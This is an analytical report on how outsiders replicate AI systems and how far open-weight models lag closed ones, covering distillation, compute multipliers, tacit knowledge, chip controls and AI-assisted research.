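Open-R1, a Hugging Face project, set out to rebuild R1's missing data and code in public. Its developers collected 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. A program checked most of the solutions, and a language model judged 12%. A subset of 94,000 problems gave better results than the full set, possibly because the other problems were too easy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on that data scored 36.7 on AIME 2024, well below the 55.5 of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The project had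 more influence through its data, which was the main source for 72,000 of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 129,000 questions.

Reinforcement learning could still improve a model that had already been distilled from R1. Skywork's developers used it to raise the score of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model on one exam from 72.6 to 79.7, almost equal to R1's 79.8. Their model was far smaller than R1, but it still depended on R1, whose outputs had been used to train the model they started from.

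The scores probably overstate what the copies can do. On the 2025 exam, Skywork's model scored 69.0, Light-R1's 64.3 and OpenThoughts' 49.3, each at least eight points below its 2024 score. The newer exam may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the older questions. Light-R1's developers found questions from another common test, MATH-500, in several of the public datasets, including Open-R1's. Only two of the fine-tuning projects that Zhang and colleagues reviewed described properly removing test questions from their data.

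### Open recipes in 2026

GRPO and DAPO remained standard baselines a year after R1. *RPO* (2026) compares both with a method that trains on partial reasoning, starting from DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each experiment ran three times, unlike DAPO's much larger runs. The new method was more accurate than GRPO and DAPO at both sizes when it included a reward based partly on answer length, but it sometimes lost accuracy without one.

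## How much performance the undisclosed details account for

In three of the six cases, outsiders beat the original system on a shared test before they learned what its developers had withheld. In the other three, the developers never released their strongest version, so nobody could run a fair comparison.

| Case | What the developer withheld | First measured gap | Time to parity | What closed the gap | Did a copy overtake it? |
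|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (AlphaZero) | Search constant and its scale, temperature rule, code, weights | None | About a year, disputed | Volunteers' games, bug fixes, DeepMind's 2018 paper | Untested |
| Go (AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero) | Search settings, code, weights | None | About 7 months to superhuman play; parity untested | Facebook's 2,000 GPUs | Untested, but KataGo beat Facebook's copy with about 1/50 of the compute |
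| GPT-3 | Filtered data, two book collections, training code, weights | About 2% (OPT-175B), probably more | 23 months by Cottier's count, 33 to LLaMA | More text per parameter, better architecture | Yes, on most benchmarks |
| CLIP | 400 million training pairs | 0.4 to 2.8 points on ImageNet | About 2 years with extra training, under 3 at equal compute | Better data selection | Yes, on ImageNet |
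| Human feedback (summaries) | Most of the training code | None | About 4 years | Details inferred from OpenAI's older code, open base models | Not shown at equal size |
| Reasoning (DeepSeek's Qwen run) | Settings, questions, code | 17 points on AIME 2024 | 4 months or less | Changes to GRPO, or a return to PPO | Yes, 50 to 60 against 47 |

Only three rows give the first gap as a number, and each uses a different test. The time outsiders took to reach parity also tracks rather poorly with how much the developer withheld. OpenAI released its equations and human comparisons for summaries, and outsiders still took about four years to match its results. Several teams passed DeepSeek's score within months, although DeepSeek had withheld most of its settings. Those teams could download the base model DeepSeek had used, whereas the open models used in the summary replication did not exist until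 December 2022. How quickly outsiders can replicate a system therefore depends at least as much on what else they have as on what the developer withheld.

### Turning a score gap into compute

Three points on ImageNet and 17 on AIME are not comparable as they stand, but compute multipliers would put them in one unit. Suppose a score rises by $b$ points each time training compute doubles. Closing a gap of $g$ points then takes $g/b$ doublings, and each doubling multiplies the compute by two, so

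$$\text{compute multiplier} = 2^{g/b}$$

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used this approach to estimate how much extra compute would match the gains from techniques that developers add after pretraining. In one case, researchers trained a model to check mathematical solutions using human judgements of every step, instead of only the final answer, and the score rose by 8 points. A model with about 200 times as much pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher without the technique. A 200-fold increase is 7.6 doublings, so $b$ is about 2.6 points per doubling. Since $2^{8/2.6}$ is about 8, the better checker raised the score on that test by roughly as much as eight times the pretraining compute would have.

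Among the six cases, CLIP suits the method best, because outsiders trained OpenAI's design for equally long on other data. The L/14 model that Cherti and colleagues trained on LAION-400M scored 2.8 points below OpenAI's on ImageNet. The calculation needs two assumptions: that the data explains the whole gap, and that error keeps falling by about 7% per doubling, the trend they fitted to the open models. The model's error was 27.2%, so one doubling removes about 2.0 points, and

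$$2^{2.8/2.0} = 2^{1.4} \approx 2.6$$

OpenAI's private data was thus worth about 2.6 times the training compute. That matches the extra training Cherti and colleagues needed to almost catch up, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the same gap gives estimates from 2.0 to 3.6 depending on the choice of $b$. OpenAI's own models improved faster with compute, by about 2.9 points per doubling at this level of error, which gives 2.0. Between the two L/14 models that Cherti and colleagues trained on the larger LAION-2B, the score rose from 73.1 to 75.2, or 1.5 points per doubling, which gives 3.6.

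The formula can also go badly wrong. When Cherti and colleagues trained the L/14 model for 34 billion pairs instead of 13 billion, still on LAION-400M, its accuracy hardly moved, because the model had run out of new examples. When accuracy levels off like this, $b$ is close to zero. If $b$ were 0.1, the formula would convert the same gap to a multiplier of 268 million, even though 2.6 times the training on a larger dataset closed most of the gap.

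Extrapolation causes similar trouble. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from fine-tuning a language model on carefully cleaned scientific text and then taking the most common of its many answers. Assuming that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, they estimated that the gain on a benchmark of competition mathematics was equivalent to using 1,200,000 times as much training compute. They thought some estimates made this way were implausibly high and blamed the straight-line assumption. A direct comparison gave a more modest figure. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 540 billion, which suggests a gain of more than 67 times.

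A failed run cannot be placed on the curve. Converting the gap between the collapsed and the successful PPO runs in the summary replication would only measure the effect of an unlucky random seed.

For most of the six cases, $b$ is unknown. Meta trained OPT-175B at full size once, and DAPO's ablation gives one score for each method, so neither shows how performance would have risen with more compute. OpenAI never disclosed how much compute o1 used.

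### Why the answer is a range

Even with a reliable curve, a detail has no single multiplier, because its value depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. For 2023 levels, they extrapolate a 352-fold gain from switching to early transformers, and a further 3.7-fold gain from balancing model size and training text as DeepMind's Chinchilla did. Those two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested each gave less than a twofold gain.

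Google and DeepMind published both of the techniques that Gundlach and colleagues found to have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues could test only published techniques, so they would have missed a secret one even if it were as valuable as the transformer. Their results therefore don't show that the details companies keep secret are mostly small.

How much the undisclosed details account for also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one reference algorithm and none against another. The original's undisclosed details will therefore be very valuable to a replicator who starts from an old recipe, but may be worthless to one who starts from a good recent recipe. KataGo's multiplier varied for a related reason, falling from 82 to 5 as the comparison moved from club strength to professional strength.

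Different types of detail also affect different things:

- Training data gives the clearest multiplier, but the value depends on the test. OpenAI's data was an advantage on ImageNet and a handicap on COCO retrieval.
- A hyperparameter is cheap to recover when trials are cheap, and its value is then the compute that the search consumes. When trials are expensive, one wrong guess can cost months, as it did in Leela's test20.
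- A code-level mistake can make a method fail completely. A model that never learns to end its summaries will not improve much with twice the compute.
- Engineering that keeps chips busy changes the price of training and leaves the score alone. A comparison of OPT-175B with GPT-3 would not reveal that Meta had used its GPUs more efficiently.
- Evaluation settings can look like a large advantage in training. OpenAI gained 4.8 points on ImageNet by wording CLIP's captions better, which at 2 points per doubling would count as a fivefold increase in compute.

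The measured cases support a multiplier of roughly 1 to 4 for the training details a developer withheld, with most single details below 2. This range is loose because the cases are few and none involves a recent frontier model.

### Which way the biases push

Most of the biases in this evidence make undisclosed details look less important than they are.

Failed replications are less likely to become public than successful ones. Tanksley and Wunsch cite a survey of 1,500 scientists in which more than 70% had tried and failed to reproduce someone else's experiment, and presumably few of those attempts became papers. Volunteer projects such as Leela document their failures unusually well because they work in public, but a company that spent a few million dollars on a poor copy of a rival's model has little reason to announce it. Published replications are therefore more successful on average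 than replication attempts as a whole, which makes the undisclosed details seem less important than they are.

Teams also choose which systems to replicate. Many tried to copy DeepMind's self-play method and DeepSeek's R1 because the developers were famous and had disclosed enough to make a copy look possible. According to Tanksley and Wunsch, attempts to replicate the original AlphaGo failed because it had learned from hundreds of thousands of games between strong players, and such a collection was hard to get. Replications multiplied only after AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Replications of well-disclosed systems that many people wanted to copy will therefore understate how hard it is to copy an obscure or closely guarded one.

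Later replications have advantages unrelated to recovering secrets. Meta had cheaper computation for OPT-175B than OpenAI had for GPT-3, and LLaMA benefited from later research. Employees who change companies can also bring settings they remember, which leaves little trace in a paper. All of this shortens the time a replication takes to match the original, and so lowers the estimate of how much the undisclosed details contributed. Correcting for it would require comparing the replication with what its makers could have built at the time of the original, which nobody can observe.

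A replica can match the original on one benchmark and still be weaker on other tasks, as MetaCLIP's trouble with handwritten digits showed. This again lowers the estimate of how much the undisclosed details contribute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that human-feedback training improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but gave no gain on many standard language benchmarks. A replica that matched the original only on those benchmarks would have missed almost all of the technique's effect.

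Training a replication on the original model's outputs is the most direct way to distort estimates of how much undisclosed details matter. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% of Orca's original training compute, and the resulting model roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute. ChatGPT's compute is a guess, so the gain could be anywhere from 4 to 24 times. Counting Orca as an independent replication would make OpenAI's undisclosed methods look almost useless, even though Orca got much of their effect by training on the GPT models' answers.

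The initial performance gap between a replication and the original is likely to overstate the value of what the developer withheld, mainly because the replicators' own bugs, inexperience and shortage of compute make a first attempt worse. These problems tend to disappear as a project matures, while the benefits of later hardware and research accumulate, so eventual parity is likely to understate that value.

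### The case for "it works" as the main secret

The six cases can be read as showing that the announcement itself is the most valuable information, since outsiders who know that something is possible and roughly how it works can recover the rest at modest cost. Tanksley and Wunsch took this view of AlphaZero, although they also estimated that releasing the code and trained weights would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude.

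The results support this reading in two ways. First, outsiders often reached the same performance with different methods. Some teams beat DeepSeek's score using the value model that DeepSeek had removed, and KataGo did well with a search constant very different from AlphaZero's. Second, the details were often worse than what replaced them. For example, DeepMind published a better ratio of text to parameters than OpenAI's, so nobody needed OpenAI's anymore.

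Knowing that something works also helps people decide where to focus their resources. A chapter on nuclear weapons in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), written with Graham Spinardi, gives an example from outside AI. The Soviet Union had only a modest atomic research programme until the American bombs of 1945 showed that the task was feasible, and it then made the work a top priority. Its scientists also knew that both plutonium and uranium bombs had worked, so they could concentrate on plutonium first.

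But the same chapter argues that this knowledge gave the Soviet Union only part of what it needed. The chapter belongs to a body of research on tacit knowledge, which suggests that even complete written information often isn't enough.

### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

The classic study is the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days.

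In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded had learned by visiting a working laser, telephoning its makers or exchanging staff. Four of the 12 transfers he traced involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period.

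The laser's builders often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another British group found impossibly difficult. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Other details mattered more than they appeared to. Physics Today's interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives the example of a large capacitor, which a newcomer working from the circuit diagram would naturally put on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then be too long for the laser to work, but the diagram did not show this.

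Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from people who had all the particulars but had never built the laser. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run and gave up. Collins left this group out of his sample because it had only recently entered the field.

Secrecy accounts for some of these difficulties. Several scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first. Collins also conceded that a new experimental technique was an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge. Two laboratories, one British and one French, built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians, which suggests that skilled groups could sometimes build one largely by themselves.

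The barrier can last much longer than it did with lasers. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire until 1999, 20 years after they were made. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge of how to make the measurements.

### Bombs that took longer to copy than to invent

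MacKenzie and Spinardi apply the idea to nuclear weapons and offer three kinds of evidence. The history of the first bomb shows how far explicit knowledge of physics fell short of what was needed to build it. The 1942 plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants because the physicists thought the design would be easy once they had the nuclear material. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, and most of the hard problems had been in engineering.

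Nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories described something similar in interviews. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but said they still relied on judgement to know when to trust them. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but could not.

According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, every nuclear weapons programme after the first seems to have taken longer. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took five years and ended up with a different design.

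They acknowledge that each of these countries also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, so the dates don't isolate the difficulty of the design. They also acknowledge that the designers they interviewed may have had a reason to stress judgement, since the need for it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests, and that three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had. So tacit knowledge seems to have slowed the development of atomic bombs much more than that of hydrogen bombs.

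### How far volunteer AI projects fit

The volunteers behind Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero started from published papers and built very strong programs without visiting anyone at DeepMind. No laboratory in Collins's study built a working laser from written sources alone.

Software explains much of the difference. Collins found that only people who had built the laser could pass on the skill. Even they could not describe every relevant property of the apparatus, because nobody knew what they all were. Working code already contains every choice, and anyone can pass it on. Shared code can also spread mistakes, but it lets everyone else use one successful replication.

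Games also give quick feedback. A volunteer can change a setting and find out within days whether the program wins more often, so many settings that practitioners know by feel can be found by trial. When a trial took weeks, the projects were more like the laser laboratories. Leela's developers guessed at constants, much as laser builders worried about the wrong tolerances, and Matthew Lai's answers on the chess forum helped them as a telephone call to the Canadians helped the laser builders.

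A copy's success is also harder to judge for language models than for lasers or bombs, which either work or do not. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) studied psychologists who repeat one another's experiments and found that they must ask what counts as the same experiment and the same result. Replicators of GPT-3 face this question whenever they choose benchmarks and prompts.

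Large training runs probably have most in common with the bomb projects. They need many kinds of expertise at once, hardware fails constantly, and a team can make only a few full-size attempts. Cottier ranked talent second only to compute among the obstacles to copying GPT-3. Even so, he estimated that Meta's project took somewhat less time than OpenAI's, while the later bomb programmes took longer than the first. But Meta's model, OPT, was probably weaker, so Meta may have saved time partly by not fully matching GPT-3. This is also a single comparison, between two well-funded companies that shared a public literature and much public software. It is weak evidence about how long tacit knowledge would protect a developer that published neither its method nor its code.

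## What the cases imply for forecasts of diffusion

Forecasting diffusion requires estimating how long a new capability will stay with the developer that first reached it. In the six cases, outsiders took from about four months to about four years to catch up, and an average would have predicted neither extreme. The cases are more useful as evidence of what followers had to wait for than as a basis for a single estimate.

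### A model with three waits

A follower needs the idea, enough compute and a working recipe. Having the idea includes believing in it, which is where Cottier thinks Google fell short after GPT-3. Let $T_{idea}$, $T_{compute}$ and $T_{recipe}$ be the number of months after the leader's release at which the follower has each of the three. If it can work on all of them at once, the slowest decides when the final training run can start, and the diffusion lag is

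$$L = \max(T_{idea},\ T_{compute},\ T_{recipe}) + T_{run}$$

where $T_{run}$ covers the training run and the release. A follower can't look for a recipe before it has the idea, so $T_{recipe}$ is $T_{idea}$ plus the length of the search.

For a published method, $T_{idea}$ is zero. Cottier estimated it for a secret one in a study for Rethink Priorities. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it (formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow), Cottier thinks another developer would have found one or the other about six months later, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

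This judgement has little data behind it. Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than people would have expected, by averaging three figures: 25 months from the average trend in training compute, 2 months after allowing for models well above the trend, and 12 months from a remark by one researcher.

Now suppose a follower can get the compute in four months and needs three months to search for the recipe, roughly how long Cottier thought OpenAI's withheld code and data had delayed EleutherAI. The final run takes another three months, the round figure in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by a research institute on whether developers with little compute can compete. If the leader publishes, the follower has the idea at once, the recipe after three months and the compute after four, so the lag is $4 + 3 = 7$ months. If the leader keeps the method secret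 and the idea takes six months to resurface, the follower has the recipe after nine months and the lag is $9 + 3 = 12$ months.

The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Cottier's interval and for a poorer follower that needs a year to get the compute. All figures are in months.

| Follower | Published | Secret, idea after 1 month | Secret, idea after 6 | Secret, idea after 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
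| Compute after 4 months | 7 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| Compute after 12 months | 15 | 15 | 15 | 24 |

In the middle case, secrecy delays the rich follower by five months but does not delay the poor one. So secrecy mostly slows rivals that already have the chips, and a forecaster needs to know who the followers are before estimating how long a secret will delay them.

The formula underestimates the delay for followers with little compute because it treats the waits for compute and for the recipe as separate. When a team has to use its scarce chips to find the recipe, as Leela's volunteers did, the two waits partly add up.

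Companies also rarely keep a whole result secret, since they want to sell it. OpenAI's o1 is the more typical case, in that outsiders learned the idea from the announcement but not the settings. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 matched the score of a closed model from 130 days earlier. DeepSeek had a head start because its researchers had published GRPO before o1 came out.

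DeepSeek then published its method, which shortened the search for everyone else. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for this process, in which followers release tools, datasets and smaller models, and each release fills a gap for the next team. The lag for the public therefore depends on the first follower willing to publish, which may be much faster than the typical follower.

### Three months or eight

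Outsiders can test the models a company releases but cannot date its internal ones. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date is that day's lag. Epoch counts an open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data, which is a generous test. Requiring a higher score outright raises the average lag for January to May 2026 from four months to six.

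The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a related method. It estimates one ability for each model and one difficulty for each benchmark task, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, CAISI (2026) chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and included some non-public ones.

Other groups have looked at narrower abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared scores on hacking tasks, as did the UK's AI Security Institute, whose result Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR to compare how long a task open and closed models can finish. Raschka counted the days from an open model back to the first closed model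 with the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Published | Source | What the lag covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 against US models | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| August 2026 | Semafor | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
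| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. V4 matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 scored 97% on a mathematics contest where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, so the larger figure is probably the better estimate of the gap in general ability.

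The newest index figures are more favorable to open models than private tests would be. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking is wider than the general indexes suggest. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's previous model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

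Extrapolating such lags is risky. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to one benchmark and found that open models would catch up on 3 December. The forecast was partly a joke, since the post then showed that the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed near five months. On 3 December, Raschka put the lag at three months.

These figures all measure how old the performance is that the follower has now matched. A forecaster usually wants to know how long followers will need to match today's leader. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both lags for Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The trends implied that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos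 Preview on 23 December, 8.6 months after that model's release in April. Moonshot may have beaten this forecast. By 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had outscored Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same ECI as Mythos Preview, but on Raschka's index rather than the ECI.

Release dates hide part of the lead as well. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

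### Why training compute gives a different answer

Open models are years behind closed ones in training compute. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than the roughly $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ used by OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier, a difference well within the error of both estimates. GPT-5 probably used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

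Part of the explanation is that training recipes improve, so matching an old score takes less compute over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Over the six months between the two models, that accounts for a factor of about 1.6, which leaves a factor of about seven to explain.

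Distillation could account for a several-fold difference within the remaining compute gap. Public benchmarks also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, and some leaders use compute inefficiently. For example, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Training compute also excludes experiments, which use most of AI developers' compute.

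Benchmark lags, preferably from private tests, are the better basis for forecasting when a dangerous ability will be free to download. Training compute is more useful for predicting who could take the lead, because a follower that relies on copying the leader has nothing left to copy once it catches up.

### What are secret algorithms worth?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the lag was about to grow. He wrote that open models were good because developers had published nearly everything until a few years earlier. The leading companies had since stopped, he said, and almost all important algorithmic progress now happened inside them. He expected a few American companies to build a lead equivalent to having 10 or 100 times the compute, or more, unless their algorithmic secrets leaked, and he wanted the companies to guard those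 secrets far more tightly.

His own assumptions show what this requires. He put algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, so a follower whose methods are $t$ years old needs

$$10^{0.5t}$$

times as much compute as the leader for the same result. With Cottier's six months, that is a factor of 1.8, and with the 18 months at the top of his range it is 5.6. A factor of 10 needs a two-year lag in methods and a factor of 100 needs four years. The dispute therefore turns on how fast rivals rediscover things, much more than on how good the secrets are.

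Aschenbrenner could answer that progress is uneven. By Amodei's figures, most of the multipliers that companies find are small, with an occasional 10, and a company with one of the rare large ones has a much longer lead than the average suggests. Also, Cottier's estimate is for 2020, when other companies were publishing freely.

The record since 2024 goes mostly against the forecast of rapid divergence. Epoch AI's estimate of open models' average lag rose only from three months to four, though the gap on private benchmarks widened after January 2025. But distillation and DeepSeek's decision to publish helped open developers in ways Aschenbrenner's argument did not account for, so a small gap does not prove that the secrets were worth little.

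Other researchers think that secrets leak or that rivals soon rediscover them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a gap that opens and closes in cycles as rivals reverse-engineer each advance. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team nearly matched DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information, and that several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. It compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first had done it.

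The same essay argues that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, which is roughly what many Chinese developers face. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Both Chinese companies still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they have evidently not been able to copy finished recipes from others. Rich companies also gain knowledge from others by reading published papers and hiring researchers from smaller companies.

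### Does finding an algorithm take compute?

If discovering undisclosed details takes a lot of compute, the companies with the most chips will also have the best secrets. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. For the compute-intensive ones, the requirement had been doubling every year. But a limit of eight high-end GPUs would still have allowed about half of the 36. KataGo's gains on at most 28 GPUs fit this finding, though trials in Go take little compute.

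Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether researchers can replace compute for experiments. In their basic estimate, the two were substitutes. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models, the two were complements, meaning that adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little. Data from four companies aren't enough to show which estimate is right.

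How much a stolen or leaked secret helps a follower also depends on the compute needed to use it, as well as the compute needed to find it. An advance that took thousands of failed runs to find but works at any scale greatly helps a follower with little compute, who can skip the failed runs. An advance like the transformer, whose benefit Gundlach and colleagues found to grow with compute, helps the same follower much less. Aschenbrenner's case for tight security is strongest for the first type, and nobody outside the companies knows which type makes up most of their secrets.

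### Distillation

Distillation shortens two of the three waits that make up the lag, because the follower skips part of the search for a recipe and needs less compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its training included other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction.

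The data requirement is small. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

Distillation can lose much of the original model's ability, especially when the distilled model is small. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while its distilled versions scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distillation also can't copy a model that its developer has not released, and broad reasoning ability probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning.

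An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique.

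Countermeasures against distillation may be starting to work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, missed its November date for a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards. It is fairly certain that distillation shortens the lag, but much less certain by how much, because new limits on chips came in the same weeks.

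Distillation alone can't explain the timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared 64 days after a closed model first reached its score. That is too little time to collect the outputs, settle on a recipe and carry out a three-month run, so Moonshot must have done much of the work in parallel. The three-wait model assumes that a follower starts when the leader releases something, which is no longer true of the strongest followers.

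### Chip controls

Chip controls make developers wait longer for compute. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to the Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely.

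A longer interval raises the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release:

$$\text{average lag} \approx \text{lag at release} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{interval between releases}$$

If Moonshot's models trail by 2.1 months at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the average lag is 5.1 months with six months between releases and 8.1 months with 12. These figures count only Moonshot, so other companies' releases in between would lower them, while a chip shortage would probably raise the lag at release. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar upper figure of nine months.

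The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends on enforcement and on how well companies find substitutes. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs like models three or four times as large.

### Agents that rebuild research

AI agents could shorten the search for a recipe. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) asked agents to write code that reproduced the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers, without access to the original code, and graded their work on 8,316 items. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the credit. On a subset of three papers, doctoral students earned 41% after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 earned 27%.

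Those agents are now old. By Mozilla's figures, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded half of the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and open models reach such levels about four months later. Cheap agents have also come far on a task much like replication. When Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix, an attacker can try to work backwards to the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

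Agents will almost certainly shorten the lag when a method is published, because they can try the missing settings without tiring and check their results against the paper's. They help less when the method is secret or each trial is a large training run. An agent could have found the error in Leela's search scale from the clues on the forum, but it would still have needed the volunteers' computers to play the games.

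### Leaders that speed up

The leaders have the best agents, and two METR findings from November 2026 suggest that these agents are already speeding up their progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that the loss of the company's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

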